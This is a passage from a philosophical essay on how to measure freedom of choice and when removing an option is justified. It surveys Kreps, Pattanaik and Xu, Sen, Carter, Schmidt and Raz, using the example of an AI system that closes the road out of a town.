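Kreps did not assume such probabilities. He started from how a person ranks sets and imposed two conditions on a complete and consistent ranking. First, a set is at least as good as any smaller set contained in it. Second, if adding some options to a set makes no difference, adding them still makes no difference after the set has grown in other ways. He proved that a person's ranking meets both conditions exactly when she ranks sets as if she had a list of possible future tastes, gave each a probability, and valued every set A at

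V(A) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s)

where p(s) is the probability of taste s, u(x, s) is how good option x is under that taste, and the maximum is over the options in A.

Ranking sets by the number of places in them also meets both conditions. Suppose a person has four equally likely future tastes, and under each one a different one of the four places is worth 4 and the rest are worth 0. The expected value of any set is then the number of places in it. Someone hedging against a change in taste and someone who values options for their own sake could therefore rank every set identically, and we could not tell them apart by watching which sets they choose.

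How much an option adds depends on what else is in the set. In Foster's example, Kamala wants a film with dancing and no fights on some evenings, and the reverse on others. One film is worth 5 to her in the first mood and −5 in the second. Another is worth −3 and 3, and a third is worth 0 in either mood. If the moods are equally likely, each film alone has an expected value of 0. But if she can choose between the first two once she knows her mood, the pair is worth (5 + 3)/2 = 4. Adding the third film does not raise that value, because she would never pick it.

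Flexibility is also useless to someone who has to commit too early. If the woman had to settle somewhere for life before learning her future tastes, she would choose the coast on either day, with an expected value of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7. She would then lose nothing if "outside" were closed, because the loss of 0.3 arises only if she could otherwise have moved after learning her tastes.

A resident whose tastes will never change may still need a spare option. Barberà and Birgit Grodal considered people who don't know which of their options will still be available when they need them. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the system fails and the coast, the city and the farm become uninhabitable. If having nowhere to live is worth 0, the woman's expected value is 9.92 with "outside" and 9.9 without it. The difference is tiny only because 0 is a mild score for having nowhere to live.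 If the score were −1,000, closing "outside" would lower her expected value by just over 10 points, which is more than the coast is worth to her.

The weak point in the flexibility calculation is the 0.05 probability that the woman will want to leave. If the system reduced that probability to zero, her expected value on Tuesday would return to 10 with the gate still shut. Designers should therefore not use this measure, or Goodin and Jackson's expected interference, to score a system that can influence people's tastes.

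### Counting

Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu wanted to rank sets by the freedom they offer, whatever use anyone makes of it. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms:

1. Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
2. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
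3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing it from both, does not change how they compare.

The first axiom implies that {coast} ties with {outside}. Adding the city to both preserves the tie under the third axiom, so {coast, city} ties with {outside, city}. Similarly, {city} ties with {farm}, so {outside, city} ties with {outside, farm}. Therefore {coast, city} ties with {outside, farm}, although the two sets share no options. Repeating these steps shows that any two sets of the same size tie. The second axiom ranks {coast, outside} above {coast}. Adding the city and the farm to both shows that Monday's set ranks above Tuesday's. The only ranking that fits all three axioms is by the number of options, which falls from 4 to 3.

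Pattanaik and Xu's theorem supports ranking sets by the number of options they contain, which registers the closure. But they themselves called counting a "naive principle", and Pattanaik later wrote with Barberà and colleagues that he and Xu were among the many people who found it too naive. The difficulty is that the axioms look harmless individually but together imply a rule that seems wrong.

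*Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity* (Bervoets and Gravel, 2006) gives an example with near-identical options. A traveller who can only go by blue car may be as free as one who can only go by train. If both are also offered a red car, then by the third axiom they are still equally free, though one can choose between a car and a train and the other only between two colours of car. Similarly, a system that had to keep the count at 4 could close "outside" and build a second estate on the coast that differed from the first only in its front doors.

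Foster weakened the axioms in turn to find which one was responsible for the result. If the second requires only that an extra option never reduces freedom, one more ranking becomes possible, in which all sets tie. If the third also drops the part about removing options, a person can count options only up to some ceiling. With a ceiling of three, the residents lose nothing on Tuesday. Foster concludes that the first axiom is mainly responsible, because it treats options as indistinguishable. The car example suggests that the third is at fault too, since a red car adds less to a blue car than it adds to a train.

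Counting options also gives the same result whether a locked gate or a flood removes them. The philosopher Martin van Hees separates the options that are technically feasible from those that other people permit. One of his measures is the number of permitted options divided by the number of feasible ones. With the gate locked, three of four feasible places are permitted, so the ratio is 0.75. If a flood had made life outside impossible, all three feasible places would be permitted and the ratio would be 1. This fits Berlin's view that only other people can take away liberty. But someone has to determine which options were feasible before the system acted. Otherwise the system could raise its score from 0.75 to 1 by ruining the land beyond the gate.

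### Options that differ

Measuring variety is an obvious way to deal with near-identical options. In a later paper, Pattanaik and Xu sorted options into groups of similar ones and counted the groups. The two cars then count once, and the new estate on the coast does not make up for the closure of "outside". But their method classes any two options as either similar or not, so it cannot represent the partial similarity of a farm that is a little like living outside and a little like the coast.

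Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, compares the ranges that sets of options cover and offers ways to settle conflicts between range and number. For example, a scale of self-reliance might place the town's options at 0 (the city), 1 (the coast), 3 (the farm) and 10 ("outside"). Closing "outside" then cuts the range by 70%, from 10 to 3, but the number of options by only a quarter. If the scale measured distance from the sea instead, the closure might not change the range. A measure of range therefore needs a good case for the dimensions it uses, and people who disagree about whether self-reliance matters will disagree about those dimensions.

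Bervoets and Gravel need less information. They rank each set by its most dissimilar pair of options, so they need to know only which pairs are more dissimilar than which others. In their example, walking and taking the train are the two most different ways to travel between two cities. A traveller who can do either therefore has more variety than one who can cycle, drive or take the train, which seems plausible. But she also has as much variety as someone who can do all four, which seems implausible, as Bervoets and Gravel acknowledge. Similarly, if the city and "outside" were the town's most dissimilar pair, the system could have closed the coast and the farm on Monday without reducing diversity by this measure. Bervoets and Gravel suggest breaking ties by comparing the second most dissimilar pair, then the third, and so on.

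### What a reasonable person might want

Sen asked whether the option of being beheaded at dawn would add to anyone's freedom. It would if freedom were measured by simply counting options. *Ranking opportunity sets, indirect utility and indifferences* (Potoms and Lauwers, 2012) quotes Pattanaik and Xu's later concession that such an option normally adds no freedom, even for people who value freedom for its own sake.

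In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu therefore proposed counting only those options that a reasonable person in the chooser's position might rank best. Nobody reasonable would rank beheading best, so it adds nothing. Some reasonable people do choose hard and independent lives, so "outside" probably counts, and the total falls from 4 to 3. This holds even though the woman on the coast rates "outside" at 2 and the system has made sure she always will. Barberà and colleagues mention an alternative, which is to use the preferences that people in the society actually have. In the plain case nobody wants to live outside, so the total on that version is 3 on both days. The system can't influence the version based on what people might reasonably want, but that version requires someone to decide who is reasonable.

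The first of the 1990 axioms is hard to combine with reasonable preferences, as Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had already shown in 1982. Suppose every reasonable person would rather live on the coast than in a burning house. Adding the coast to a set that contains only the burning house must then increase freedom, while adding the burning house to a set that contains only the coast must leave freedom unchanged. But under the axiom, the two single-option sets offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice. Having both options would then offer more freedom than having only the coast and also exactly the same amount, so one of the principles must be dropped.

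Sugden's candidate is the principle that an option everyone would want always adds to freedom. Suppose the system builds palaces that every reasonable person would rank first. The coast, the city, the farm and "outside" are then nobody's best option, so the 1998 count drops from 4 to 1 even though all four are still available. Sugden would not find this absurd. If choosing matters because it exercises a person's judgement, an option that is obviously best leaves her with less to think about. Pattanaik and Xu also offered a second rule, which disregards any option in one set if everyone could find something better in the other. Under this rule, the set with palaces scores 1 and the set without them scores 0. The two rules give opposite rankings when a new option is better for everyone, which is the kind of option a very generous AI system might add. Choosing between them requires a view about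 why options are valuable.

Foster's own method connects several of these measures. He counts an option as effectively in a person's set if, whatever her tastes turn out to be, she has something at least as good. If we know for certain that the woman prefers the coast to everything else, "outside" is still effectively in her set on Tuesday, and the count stays at 4. In this case the method is a form of indirect utility. If she could have any tastes, only the options she actually has count, and the total falls from 4 to 3, as it does for Pattanaik and Xu in 1990. Between these extremes, the count falls to 3 only if she might have tastes that rank "outside" first. Even a one-in-a-million chance of such tastes is enough, though it would hardly matter in Kreps's calculation.

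Puppe and Xu propose another middle way in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*. They call an option essential if removing it would reduce freedom. To compare two sets, they pool the options and count how many of the pool's essential options each set contains. The resulting rankings can be circular, with a set of three options ranked above a set of two, the set of two above a single option, and the single option above the set of three.

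### How good the options are

Sen rejects the axiom that all sets with one option offer equal freedom. He compares being allowed only to hop home from the office on one leg with being allowed only to walk. He wants to walk, so he thinks it absurd to say that he has as much effective freedom when he has to hop. Nor would someone who could already walk home become much freer if he were also allowed to hop. Sen holds that we cannot judge how much freedom a set offers without considering how good its options are.

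One way to account for both number and quality is to compare the best options first and use the number of options to break ties. Monday's set then ranks higher, because both sets contain the coast and Monday's has one more option. Comparing the number first has the odd result that a choice between the farm and "outside" ranks above the coast alone. A third method is to weight number and quality, but the weights then determine how much quality a person should give up for an extra option, and the mathematics doesn't determine the weights. Under all three methods, adding the option of being beheaded also improves a set. Potoms and Lauwers avoid this by counting only the options that tie for best. The woman has one such option on each day, so by their rule she loses nothing.

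In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries about these disagreements. Participants compared the hospitals available to two fictional patients. Each hospital had a score for staff and a score for comfort. In one comparison, each patient had only one hospital, which scored 80% on both measures for one patient and 60% on both for the other. Of the participants, 55% said the two patients were equally free, as Pattanaik and Xu's axiom requires. Another 42% said the patient with the better hospital had more freedom, which is Sen's view.

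The comparison most like the town's added a very bad hospital, scoring 20% and 30%, to two good ones. Of the participants, 55% thought the patient with the extra hospital had more freedom, but only 25% thought he had the better insurance plan, and 28% preferred the plan without it. Overall, the researchers classed 68% of participants as ranking freedom by rules based mainly on the size of the set, including 38% who simply counted the options.

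Participants showed little sign of caring about variety. 73% judged that adding a hospital very similar to the two already available increased freedom, and 75% judged the same of a clearly different one. But two similar hospitals are still separate places, so this is a weaker test than one using two colours of car. The participants were also comparing strangers with different plans, and might have judged more harshly if someone had taken a hospital away.

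### Fasting and starving

Sen contrasts fasting with starving to show that an option a person doesn't take can affect what that person is doing. After a week without food, a fasting man and a starving man may be in the same physical condition, but the fasting man could have eaten and chose not to. If someone empties his kitchen and blocks every other way to get food, he can no longer fast, even if he was never going to eat. Removing the option he didn't want also removes the one he wanted.

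For some residents, living on the coast may not be the same option on Tuesday as on Monday, though the calculations so far assumed it was. Suppose that every spring the woman thinks about leaving but stays for the sake of an elderly neighbour. After the closure she can still live next door to him, but she can no longer turn down an independent life to do so. If turning it down was part of what she rated at 10, even the indirect utility of her set has fallen.

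We have to use this move sparingly, because if we described options finely enough, closing any one of them would remove all the others. Living on the coast while the gate is open would count as a different option from living there while it is shut. Fasting is a special case because refusing food is part of what fasting is, whereas most people who live by the sea are not refusing anything. If the woman does want to be able to turn down life outside, the closure frustrates one of her wants, so hers is no longer the plain case.

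Sen can reply that what matters is what people have reason to value, whether or not they want it. His capability approach builds on this idea and assesses how people are doing by the lives they are able to lead. Its basic units are functionings, which *Measuring Freedom* (Silva-Leander, 2024) defines as the "beings" and "doings" that people have reason to value, such as being literate or riding a bicycle. A person's capability set contains the combinations of functionings she could achieve. The fasting man and the starving man are equally nourished, but only the fasting man has the capability to be well fed.

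Applying the approach to the town means listing ways to live instead of places. If people have reason to value providing for themselves, and nobody can do so on Tuesday, the residents have lost a capability even if none of them cares. If the system lets farmers grow their own food and treat their own injuries, most of that capability survives on the farm, and the closure takes away much less than it seemed to. But somebody must judge what the residents have reason to value, and the residents may reject that judgement. Capabilities are also hard to observe. Foster notes that Sen contributed to the United Nations' Human Development Index, which covers health, education and income, but the town's index would be the same on both days.

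### Making up for the closure

The system might try to compensate for closing "outside" by building a near-copy of the coast. It might also make sure the woman's tastes never change. The table shows how much she loses in each case. The first two rows are in points of utility and the rest are in numbers of options, so the losses are comparable only within a row.

| Measure | "Outside" closed | Closed, and a near-copy of the coast added | Closed, and her tastes can never change |
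|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect utility | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kreps's expected value | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Number of options | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of groups of similar options | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Number that a reasonable person might rank best | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row assumes that a reasonable person might rank "outside" first, and might also rank the copy of the coast first. Asking what reasonable people want therefore removes terrible options but not duplicates. Grouping similar options removes duplicates but keeps a terrible option such as being beheaded at dawn, because it is unlike the others. Excluding both requires combining the two tests and defending a standard of similarity as well as one of reasonableness.

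Kreps's measure is the easiest in the table to adapt to closures that the town could reverse. If the system reopened the road a year after anyone asked, a change of taste would leave the woman at 4 for one year instead of the rest of her life.

None of the five measures depends on how an option came to be closed. Foster describes a graduate, Jill, who becomes a teacher. Society may have ruled out engineering for her because she is a woman, a local chieftain may have pressed her until she wanted what he wanted, or an official may have made the choice for her. Sen calls how a choice comes about the process aspect of freedom, and Foster sets it aside to measure opportunities. In the town, the numbers would be the same whether the residents voted for a closure or the system kept it secret. The woman's ratings of 10, 8, 6 and 2 would also produce the same numbers whether she formed them herself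 or the system spent years teaching them to her.

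## What options are worth, and when removing one is justified

The residents have one fewer option on Tuesday, but whether that is a loss depends on why options are valuable. Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, collects the main reasons. People's tastes tend to change more than people expect, so they do well to avoid permanent commitments. They also need to explore before they settle, for example by viewing several houses before buying one.

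John Stuart Mill defended experiments in living in *On Liberty* (1859). Someone who tries an unusual life exercises her judgement and finds out what suits her, and her neighbours learn from it without having to try it themselves. If one resident spent a winter outside, the others could compare that life with their own. Options also let people express who they are. Schmidt illustrates the loss of this with an imagined Maoist regime under which everyone wears the same grey clothes and reads the same red book.

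The philosopher Thomas Hurka argued in "Why Value Autonomy?" (1987) that agency itself requires options to reject. Suppose two women live on the coast, one because she picked it from four places and the other because she had nowhere else to go. By choosing the coast, the first woman also made it true that she does not live in the city, on the farm or outside. Hurka thinks she has done more as an agent, because more of what is true of her life is her own doing. On this view, the closure cuts the number of places a resident can reject from three to two. The argument seems weaker for an option the resident never thought of, since it would be odd to credit her with rejecting it. Residents who seriously considered leaving may therefore lose something that the others don't.

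Letting people choose is also a way of respecting them. Darwall's *Value of Autonomy* connects this respect with a person's authority to make claims and demands on others. A resident who tells the system that where she lives is up to her is making such a demand, and she can make it without claiming to know where she would be happiest. If she has that authority, the system can wrong her by taking the decision away, even if it decides well.

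### Carter's comparison with money

Several of these reasons apply to any option, regardless of what it lets a person do. The philosopher Michael Garnett sets out a standard distinction, taken from Ian Carter, between a freedom's specific and non-specific value. Its specific value is its value as the freedom to do a particular thing, such as practise a religion. Its non-specific value is the value it has simply as freedom.

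Carter explains the idea by comparing freedom to money. People want money partly for things they already have in mind, such as a bar of chocolate, and partly for whatever they may want later. If a bank took £1,000 from a customer's savings, it could hardly defend itself by showing that she had no plans to spend it. In *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella, 2021), Carter concludes that if freedom is valuable as such, the value of a set of options depends partly on how much freedom it contains, and we have to measure that amount without considering how good each option is.

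Money is valuable only for what it can buy, and the non-specific value of options could also be entirely instrumental, so one can accept Carter's comparison without believing that freedom is good for its own sake. But money can buy almost anything, while living outside is one way of living. Losing the option to live there might be more like losing a gift card for a shop one never visits. How much non-specific value the residents have lost then depends on how much they could have done outside.

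### A system that predicts every want

If the system could predict what every resident will want for the rest of her life, the comparison with money would be much weaker, because people save mainly for needs they can't foresee. Residents wouldn't have to keep an option in reserve if the system could open the road the day before they wanted it. They also wouldn't have to explore to find out what they liked, because the system could tell them.

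What people want depends partly on the options they have. Suppose an AI system closes the road out of a town and predicts that a woman who lives there will never want to leave. It may be right, but only because she will never meet anyone who has left. If the road had stayed open, a neighbour might have gone and come back with stories, and she might have followed. A forecast that assumes the road is closed doesn't cover that case. To show that she loses nothing by the closure, the system would have to compare her wants in both futures and decide which should count.

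Other reasons to value options still apply even if the two futures turn out the same. T. M. Scanlon wrote in "The Significance of Choice" (1988) that he wants to choose his own furniture and pictures, even if a decorator would choose better, because he wants them to reflect his taste. If the system orders the same scarf that a man would have picked for his wife, he still hasn't chosen it for her. Mill's point about judgement also applies, because people develop judgement by using it. So do Hurka's argument and the appeal to respect, since neither depends on anyone being ignorant of what people want.

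Wall's *Autonomy and Options* discusses a person in this position. She gets whatever she would have chosen, because she would have chosen it, but has no control over whether she gets it. Wall judges that her life lacks something even if she is satisfied with it. That seems right, but she lacks the power to choose, which a resident who picks between the coast, the city and the farm still has on Tuesday. The reasons that still hold under perfect prediction are therefore good reasons for people to make their own choices from a decent number of options, but weaker reasons for keeping any one option that nobody wants.

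### Doubts about the value of freedom itself

*The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value* (Pellegrino, 2014) describes a case much like the town's. Vasilij and Rose are contented communists in the 1970s. Vasilij lives in Moscow, where he has no alternative. Rose lives in New York, where she could have done many other things but spends her free time campaigning for the party. Many people think Rose has the better life, although both get what they want. An obvious explanation is that her extra freedom has value of its own.

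Pellegrino rejects this explanation because it lets the value of extra options keep adding up. Suppose living on the coast is worth 10 and each option, however worthless in itself, adds 0.01 as freedom. A choice among 1,100 worthless options is then worth 11, more than the 10.01 a resident gets if the coast is her only option. He calls this the liberal repugnant conclusion. He thinks freedom merely enables other things to have value. A life as a musician may be worth less if the musician didn't choose it, but the freedom to choose it adds no value of its own. On this account, the woman on the coast seems to lose nothing on Tuesday, because she can still freely choose her life there from three places.

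We can avoid the repugnant conclusion without going that far. Carter says that the value of freedom as such and the value of particular freedoms both matter, so he doesn't have to ignore how good the coast is. And if each further option adds less than the one before, the total can stay below a ceiling. With a ceiling of 5, no number of worthless options would outweigh the coast. But this reply also implies that people who already have a great many options lose very little when one of them is removed.

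Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that freedom of choice is not valuable for its own sake at all. His example is insurance. A rational person might buy it or might skip it to save money, but every rational person would rather have it free. His conditions, which are close to Jones and Sugden's, then lead to a contradiction:

1. A choice between buying and skipping offers more valuable freedom than having to buy, because rational people can differ about which is better.
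2. Adding free insurance to that choice cannot make the freedom it offers less valuable.
3. If someone already has free insurance, being allowed to buy it or skip it adds nothing of value, because no rational person would do either.
4. So being forced to take free insurance offers more valuable freedom than being forced to buy it.
5. But neither person has any choice, so neither can have more valuable freedom of choice than the other.

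Carter has a reason to reject step 3, since he measures freedom independently of how good the options are. But if he rejected it, he would have to say that options no rational person would take can make someone's freedom more valuable, which Gustafsson finds implausible. Gustafsson agrees that choice is often instrumentally valuable, so he can still accept all of Carter's comparison with money.

### The costs of having more options

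Gerald Dworkin's "Is More Choice Better than Less?" (1982) argues that an extra option can leave a person worse off, even though she doesn't have to take it. The paper attacks the reasoning people often use to defend extra options, set out in Pomona College's course notes *Dworkin on Choice*, that a person who doesn't want the option is no worse off and a person who does want it is better off. Choosing takes time, effort and information. A person who can choose also becomes responsible for the result, including the result of leaving things as they are, and other people can pressure her to choose what they want.

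Students and teachers at Pomona College gave their own examples. One student said that a college's liberal drinking policy can create unwanted pressure to drink. A professor suggested that birth control and abortion made women responsible for deciding whether to have a child outside marriage, which reduced the pressure on men to marry. It is unclear from the notes whether women's welfare fell as a result, and a full account would have to include what women gained from controlling when they had children.

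The open gate could similarly harm people who never use it. When a resident complains about how the system runs the hospital, her neighbours can tell her that she is free to leave, which they couldn't say if the gate were closed. But they would be wrong to dismiss her complaint either way, and the residents could deal with this more directly by taking complaints seriously.

The best-known evidence that more options can make people choose worse or not at all comes from a study that the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop, sometimes with 24 jams and sometimes with 6. About 60% of passing customers stopped at the larger display and 40% at the smaller one. Of those who stopped, 3% bought jam after seeing the larger display, compared with 30% for the smaller one. So about 12% of everyone who passed the smaller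 display bought jam, and fewer than 2% of those who passed the larger one did.

Iyengar and Lepper also had people choose from either 6 or 30 chocolates. Those with 30 found the choice harder and were less satisfied with what they picked. But they also enjoyed making the choice more, a result that Reason (2004) stresses in reply to the idea that people want fewer choices.

The psychologist Barry Schwartz argued that abundant choice makes many people unhappy. His Scientific American article *The Tyranny of Choice* reports that "maximizers", who always look for the best option, were less happy and more depressed than people who settle for something good enough. But this is a correlation, and unhappy people may search harder for something better.

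Later research weakened the general claim. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants in 2010 and found an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. More choice was worse in some experiments and better in others. In 2015, Alexander Chernev and colleagues analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants to find out when overload occurs. It was more likely when the task was difficult, the options were hard to compare, people didn't know what they liked, or they had to make a decision instead of just browsing.

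Iyengar and Schwartz have also studied the problem of having too few options. In a 2022 study with Elena Reutskaja and Nathan Cheek, they surveyed more than 7,000 people in six countries about everyday choices. Outside the United States, people were more likely to report having too few options than too many.

These findings give the system little reason to close the gate. The residents know where they want to live, and they have only four places to choose from, far fewer than the 24 jams. Someone who finds choosing a burden can ask the system for a shortlist, so it doesn't need to remove options for her. Schmidt points out that being able to let an expert choose is an extra option, and that arranging options well increases people's freedom. If Amazon's 75 million products were in no order, its customers could hardly find anything to buy.

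### Whether people already have enough

Schmidt mainly argues against what he calls the Sufficiency View, which is that societies should expand choice only up to some level not far above what well-off people in rich liberal countries enjoy today. He associates it with several philosophers, including Joseph Raz, who held that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of options. Schmidt's alternative, Liberal Optimism, is the view that expanding people's choices far beyond present levels should remain an important goal, though other values can outweigh it.

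Schmidt argues partly from history. In 1982, when Dworkin's article appeared, income per person in northern Europe was 40–45% lower than today and social norms were much less open to different ways of living. Someone might have said then that people had enough choice, and we would now think they were wrong. Schmidt suspects that our descendants will think the same of anyone who says we have enough choice today.

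He also cites a study in which researchers asked people at random moments whether they would like to skip to the end of what they were doing. On average, they wanted to skip about 40% of their day, including 69% of the time they spent at work. They thought that someone leading a good life would want to skip no more than 15%. Schmidt infers that there is plenty of room for valuable new choices, such as working less.

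Neither argument quite shows that additional options are valuable in themselves. A defender of the Sufficiency View can welcome better medicine and less commuting because each is good in its own right, as Schmidt allows. People may want a machine to do the washing-up without caring how many ways they could spend the evening. Schmidt has more direct evidence from a study of 56 countries by Ronald Inglehart and colleagues, which found that happiness rose with how much free choice and control people felt they had. But that measures a feeling of control, which could be just as strong on Tuesday as on Monday.

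Schmidt grants that someone with near-infinite options might gain nothing from another hundred. People whose AI system supplies almost anything may be close to that point, so his case for more choice today does not automatically apply to them. But he thinks some options contribute more than others. The fiftieth brand of bottled water adds almost nothing, while good housing or education opens up many further options. "Outside" is unlike the other places in the town and leads to a whole way of life, so the residents could have more consumer goods than they can use and still lose a good deal when the gate closes.

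### What people give up to stay in control

Experiments show that people will pay to make decisions themselves. David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler (2014) had participants bet either on their own ability to answer a quiz question or on a partner's. They also asked participants how likely they and their partners were to answer correctly. Based on those estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money. They actually did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

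People might also bet on themselves out of pride. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz (2014) designed an experiment that isolates the value of holding the right to decide. One player in each pair could either choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it, or pass both decisions to the other player. More effort made success more likely but cost whoever made the decisions money. The first player stated the lowest effort by her partner at which she would be willing to hand over the decisions. At that level, keeping the decisions and passing them on should be equally attractive to her.

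The researchers then turned both possibilities into lotteries, with the same chances and payments but no decision for anyone to make. If the players had cared only about the outcomes, they would have valued the two lotteries equally. On average, they valued the lottery that matched handing over the decision 16.7% more, so they had been giving up better prospects to keep the decision for themselves.

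In both experiments, the alternative to keeping control was depending on another person, who in Bartling and colleagues' game could want a different project. People may feel less need for control over a system that reliably does what they want. The data analysts who mostly followed their AI agent may have felt in control because they could always overrule it.

Neither experiment tests whether people will pay for options they don't intend to use. Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely came closer in 2004, with a computer game in which players earned money by clicking inside virtual rooms. A room disappeared if a player ignored it for long enough. Players used clicks to keep rooms available when they would have earned more by staying in the best one. This suggests that people dislike losing options, even when keeping them leaves them worse off. A sceptic could therefore argue that our sense that the town's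 residents have lost something may be the same mistake.

### The person's own good

Removing an option may be justified even when the option is worth having. The system might close the gate because life outside is dangerous. Schmidt argues that such paternalism can increase a person's freedom over her lifetime. Smoking kills up to half of smokers and shortens life by around 10 to 15 years, so someone who can't buy cigarettes may end up with more options in total than someone who can.

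The trouble with this defence in the plain case is that a closed gate protects only people who would otherwise leave. Let p be the probability that a resident would leave, h the harm she would suffer and b the benefit she would gain. Let v be whatever value the open gate has for her even if she never uses it. The expected gain from closing it is

p(h − b) − v

If nobody would ever leave, p is 0 and the closure protects no one, so any positive v makes it a net loss. If p is 0.001 and leaving would do a person 5 points more harm than good, the closure's expected benefit is only 0.005 points per person. The paternalistic case for removing an option is therefore weaker when fewer people want it. A defender of the closure can't consistently claim both that people lose nothing because nobody wants to leave and that it does a lot of good because leaving is dangerous.

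It is also hard to know that h exceeds b for those who would go. Someone who chooses a hard and independent life may give less weight to living long than the system does. Wall quotes Mill's view that a person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if it is not the best in itself. Someone who finds that view too strong can still think that the person's own priorities should count.

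To justify a permanent closure on this ground, the system would have to show that leaving is bad for everyone who would ever choose it, by standards they would accept if they were well informed. It would also have to show that no milder measure, such as a warning, a trial month or a rescue service, would work. It might be able to show both if the land beyond the gate were permanently poisoned. If the only danger were that some people can't farm, the system could teach them instead of closing the gate.

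### Ulysses and the sirens

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs them to free him. The crew restrict him at his own request, which makes this very different from paternalism.

Many people bind themselves in milder ways. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) offered 710 customers of a bank in the Philippines a savings account that locked their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. About 28% opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers who received the offer than in a control group. Self-binding can help people, but most of these customers didn't want it. The bank could offer the account to those who did without locking anyone else's savings.

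Wall explains why such restrictions can serve autonomy. Some options are "enticing", meaning that people tend to take them once they are available, even if, thinking about it beforehand, they would rather not. But people also have an interest in encountering new ways of living and changing their plans, and some of those will entice them too. Ulysses could tell his crew to ignore him because everyone knew what the song did and how long the danger would last, whereas an outsider may be unable to tell whether a resident drawn to the wilderness has fallen for a foolish dream or found something better.

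Wall also thinks autonomy limits what people may bind themselves to. He understands an autonomous life as one in which a person keeps making her own decisions, so having once chosen to give them up isn't enough. An equal marriage closes off some of a couple's future options but leaves them plenty of others. Mill thought women who freely entered polygamous marriages were putting themselves in chains. On Wall's view, a woman who entered such a marriage would lose future autonomy even if she chose it autonomously.

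Consent could therefore justify a permanent closure only for residents who knew what they were agreeing to, would keep enough options for the rest of their lives, and had a lifelong reason to distrust their later wishes. Ulysses had only a temporary reason, so his crew untied him once the ship had passed the island. The residents' consent would not bind their children or neighbours, so the system could at most keep the gate closed to those who had asked for this. Even they might want someone other than the system to hold a key, since otherwise the system would dominate them.

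### Harm to others

Mill thought society may use force against someone to prevent harm to other people, though not merely for his own good. Leaving the town could harm those who stay, because people outside the system's medical care might catch measles and bring it back. But the system could require visitors to quarantine, which would protect the town and leave the road open. Schmidt's view also accounts for such harm, because an option with serious side effects reduces what other people can do.

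A permanent ban on making a virus that could start a pandemic is much easier to justify. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody would use the option to kill ten million people, keeping it open leads to ten expected deaths. The harm would be irreversible, and a single person could cause it. Unlike the paternalistic case for closing the gate, this argument can succeed even when almost nobody wants the option, because the victims would vastly outnumber the people who lose it. The ban also barely changes how people live.

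But the system might use this narrow ban to justify a broad one. If it cannot see what people do beyond the gate, it might argue that it has to keep everyone inside to stop anyone from making a virus outside. That argument would be good only if life outside made an attack significantly more likely and narrower controls, such as restricting the necessary equipment, were inadequate. The danger would also have to last as long as the closure. If vaccines later made such viruses harmless, the system would have no reason left to keep the road shut.

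### Coordination

Sometimes people do better when each loses an option. Suppose two households on the farm share a spring, and each can either ration its water or draw freely. The table shows how much each household benefits, with the first household's number first.

| | Second household rations | Second household draws freely |
|---|---|---|
| First household rations | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First household draws freely | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

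If the second household rations, the first gets 4 by drawing freely and only 3 by rationing. If the second draws freely, the first gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by rationing. The second household faces the same payoffs, so drawing freely is better for each household whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both draw freely and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had rationed.

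If the system prevents both households from drawing freely, each loses one of its two options and gains 2 points, so both would vote for the restriction. It has to apply to both, because if the system restricted only the first household, the second would go on drawing freely and the first would get 0 points instead of 1.

This justification works because both households want to use the option the system removes. In the plain case nobody would have left, so closing the gate doesn't stop residents from harming one another in this way. It would only take away the bargaining power they had from being able to leave.

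Even when there is a real dilemma, the system need not remove the option. Suppose it charges a household f points for drawing freely. If the other household rations, drawing freely is worth 4 − f points, compared with 3 for rationing. If the other household draws freely too, it is worth 1 − f, compared with 0 for rationing. A charge of slightly more than 1 point is therefore enough to make both households ration, and a family with a sudden need for water can still pay to use more.

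A permanent ban would also have to remain justified as circumstances changed. If the system found a way to supply unlimited water, both households might get 4 by drawing freely, one point more than under the ban. A system that could supply almost anything would end many dilemmas of this kind, but not contests over rank. If each household wants a greener garden than the other's, more water won't satisfy them both, and they might have reason to want a limit that lasts as long as the rivalry.

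## Autonomy and meaningful choice

Closing the gate may not have affected the residents' autonomy, even if the system had no good reason to close it. That depends on whether autonomy requires options or only a certain attitude to one's own motives. The best-known account based on options is in Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which describes an autonomous person as part author of his own life.

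Raz set three conditions for an autonomous life, as Burra (2016) explains in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*. A person needs the mental abilities to reason, plan and be self-aware. They also need an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning that nobody coerces or manipulates them.

### The pit and the island

Raz illustrated an inadequate range of options with two imaginary people. The Man in the Pit has fallen into a hole he can't climb out of, with enough food and water to live on. He can decide whether to eat now or later, but nothing he decides will change how his life goes. The Hounded Woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Her decisions matter enormously, but she can think only about staying alive and must always choose whatever keeps her safe.

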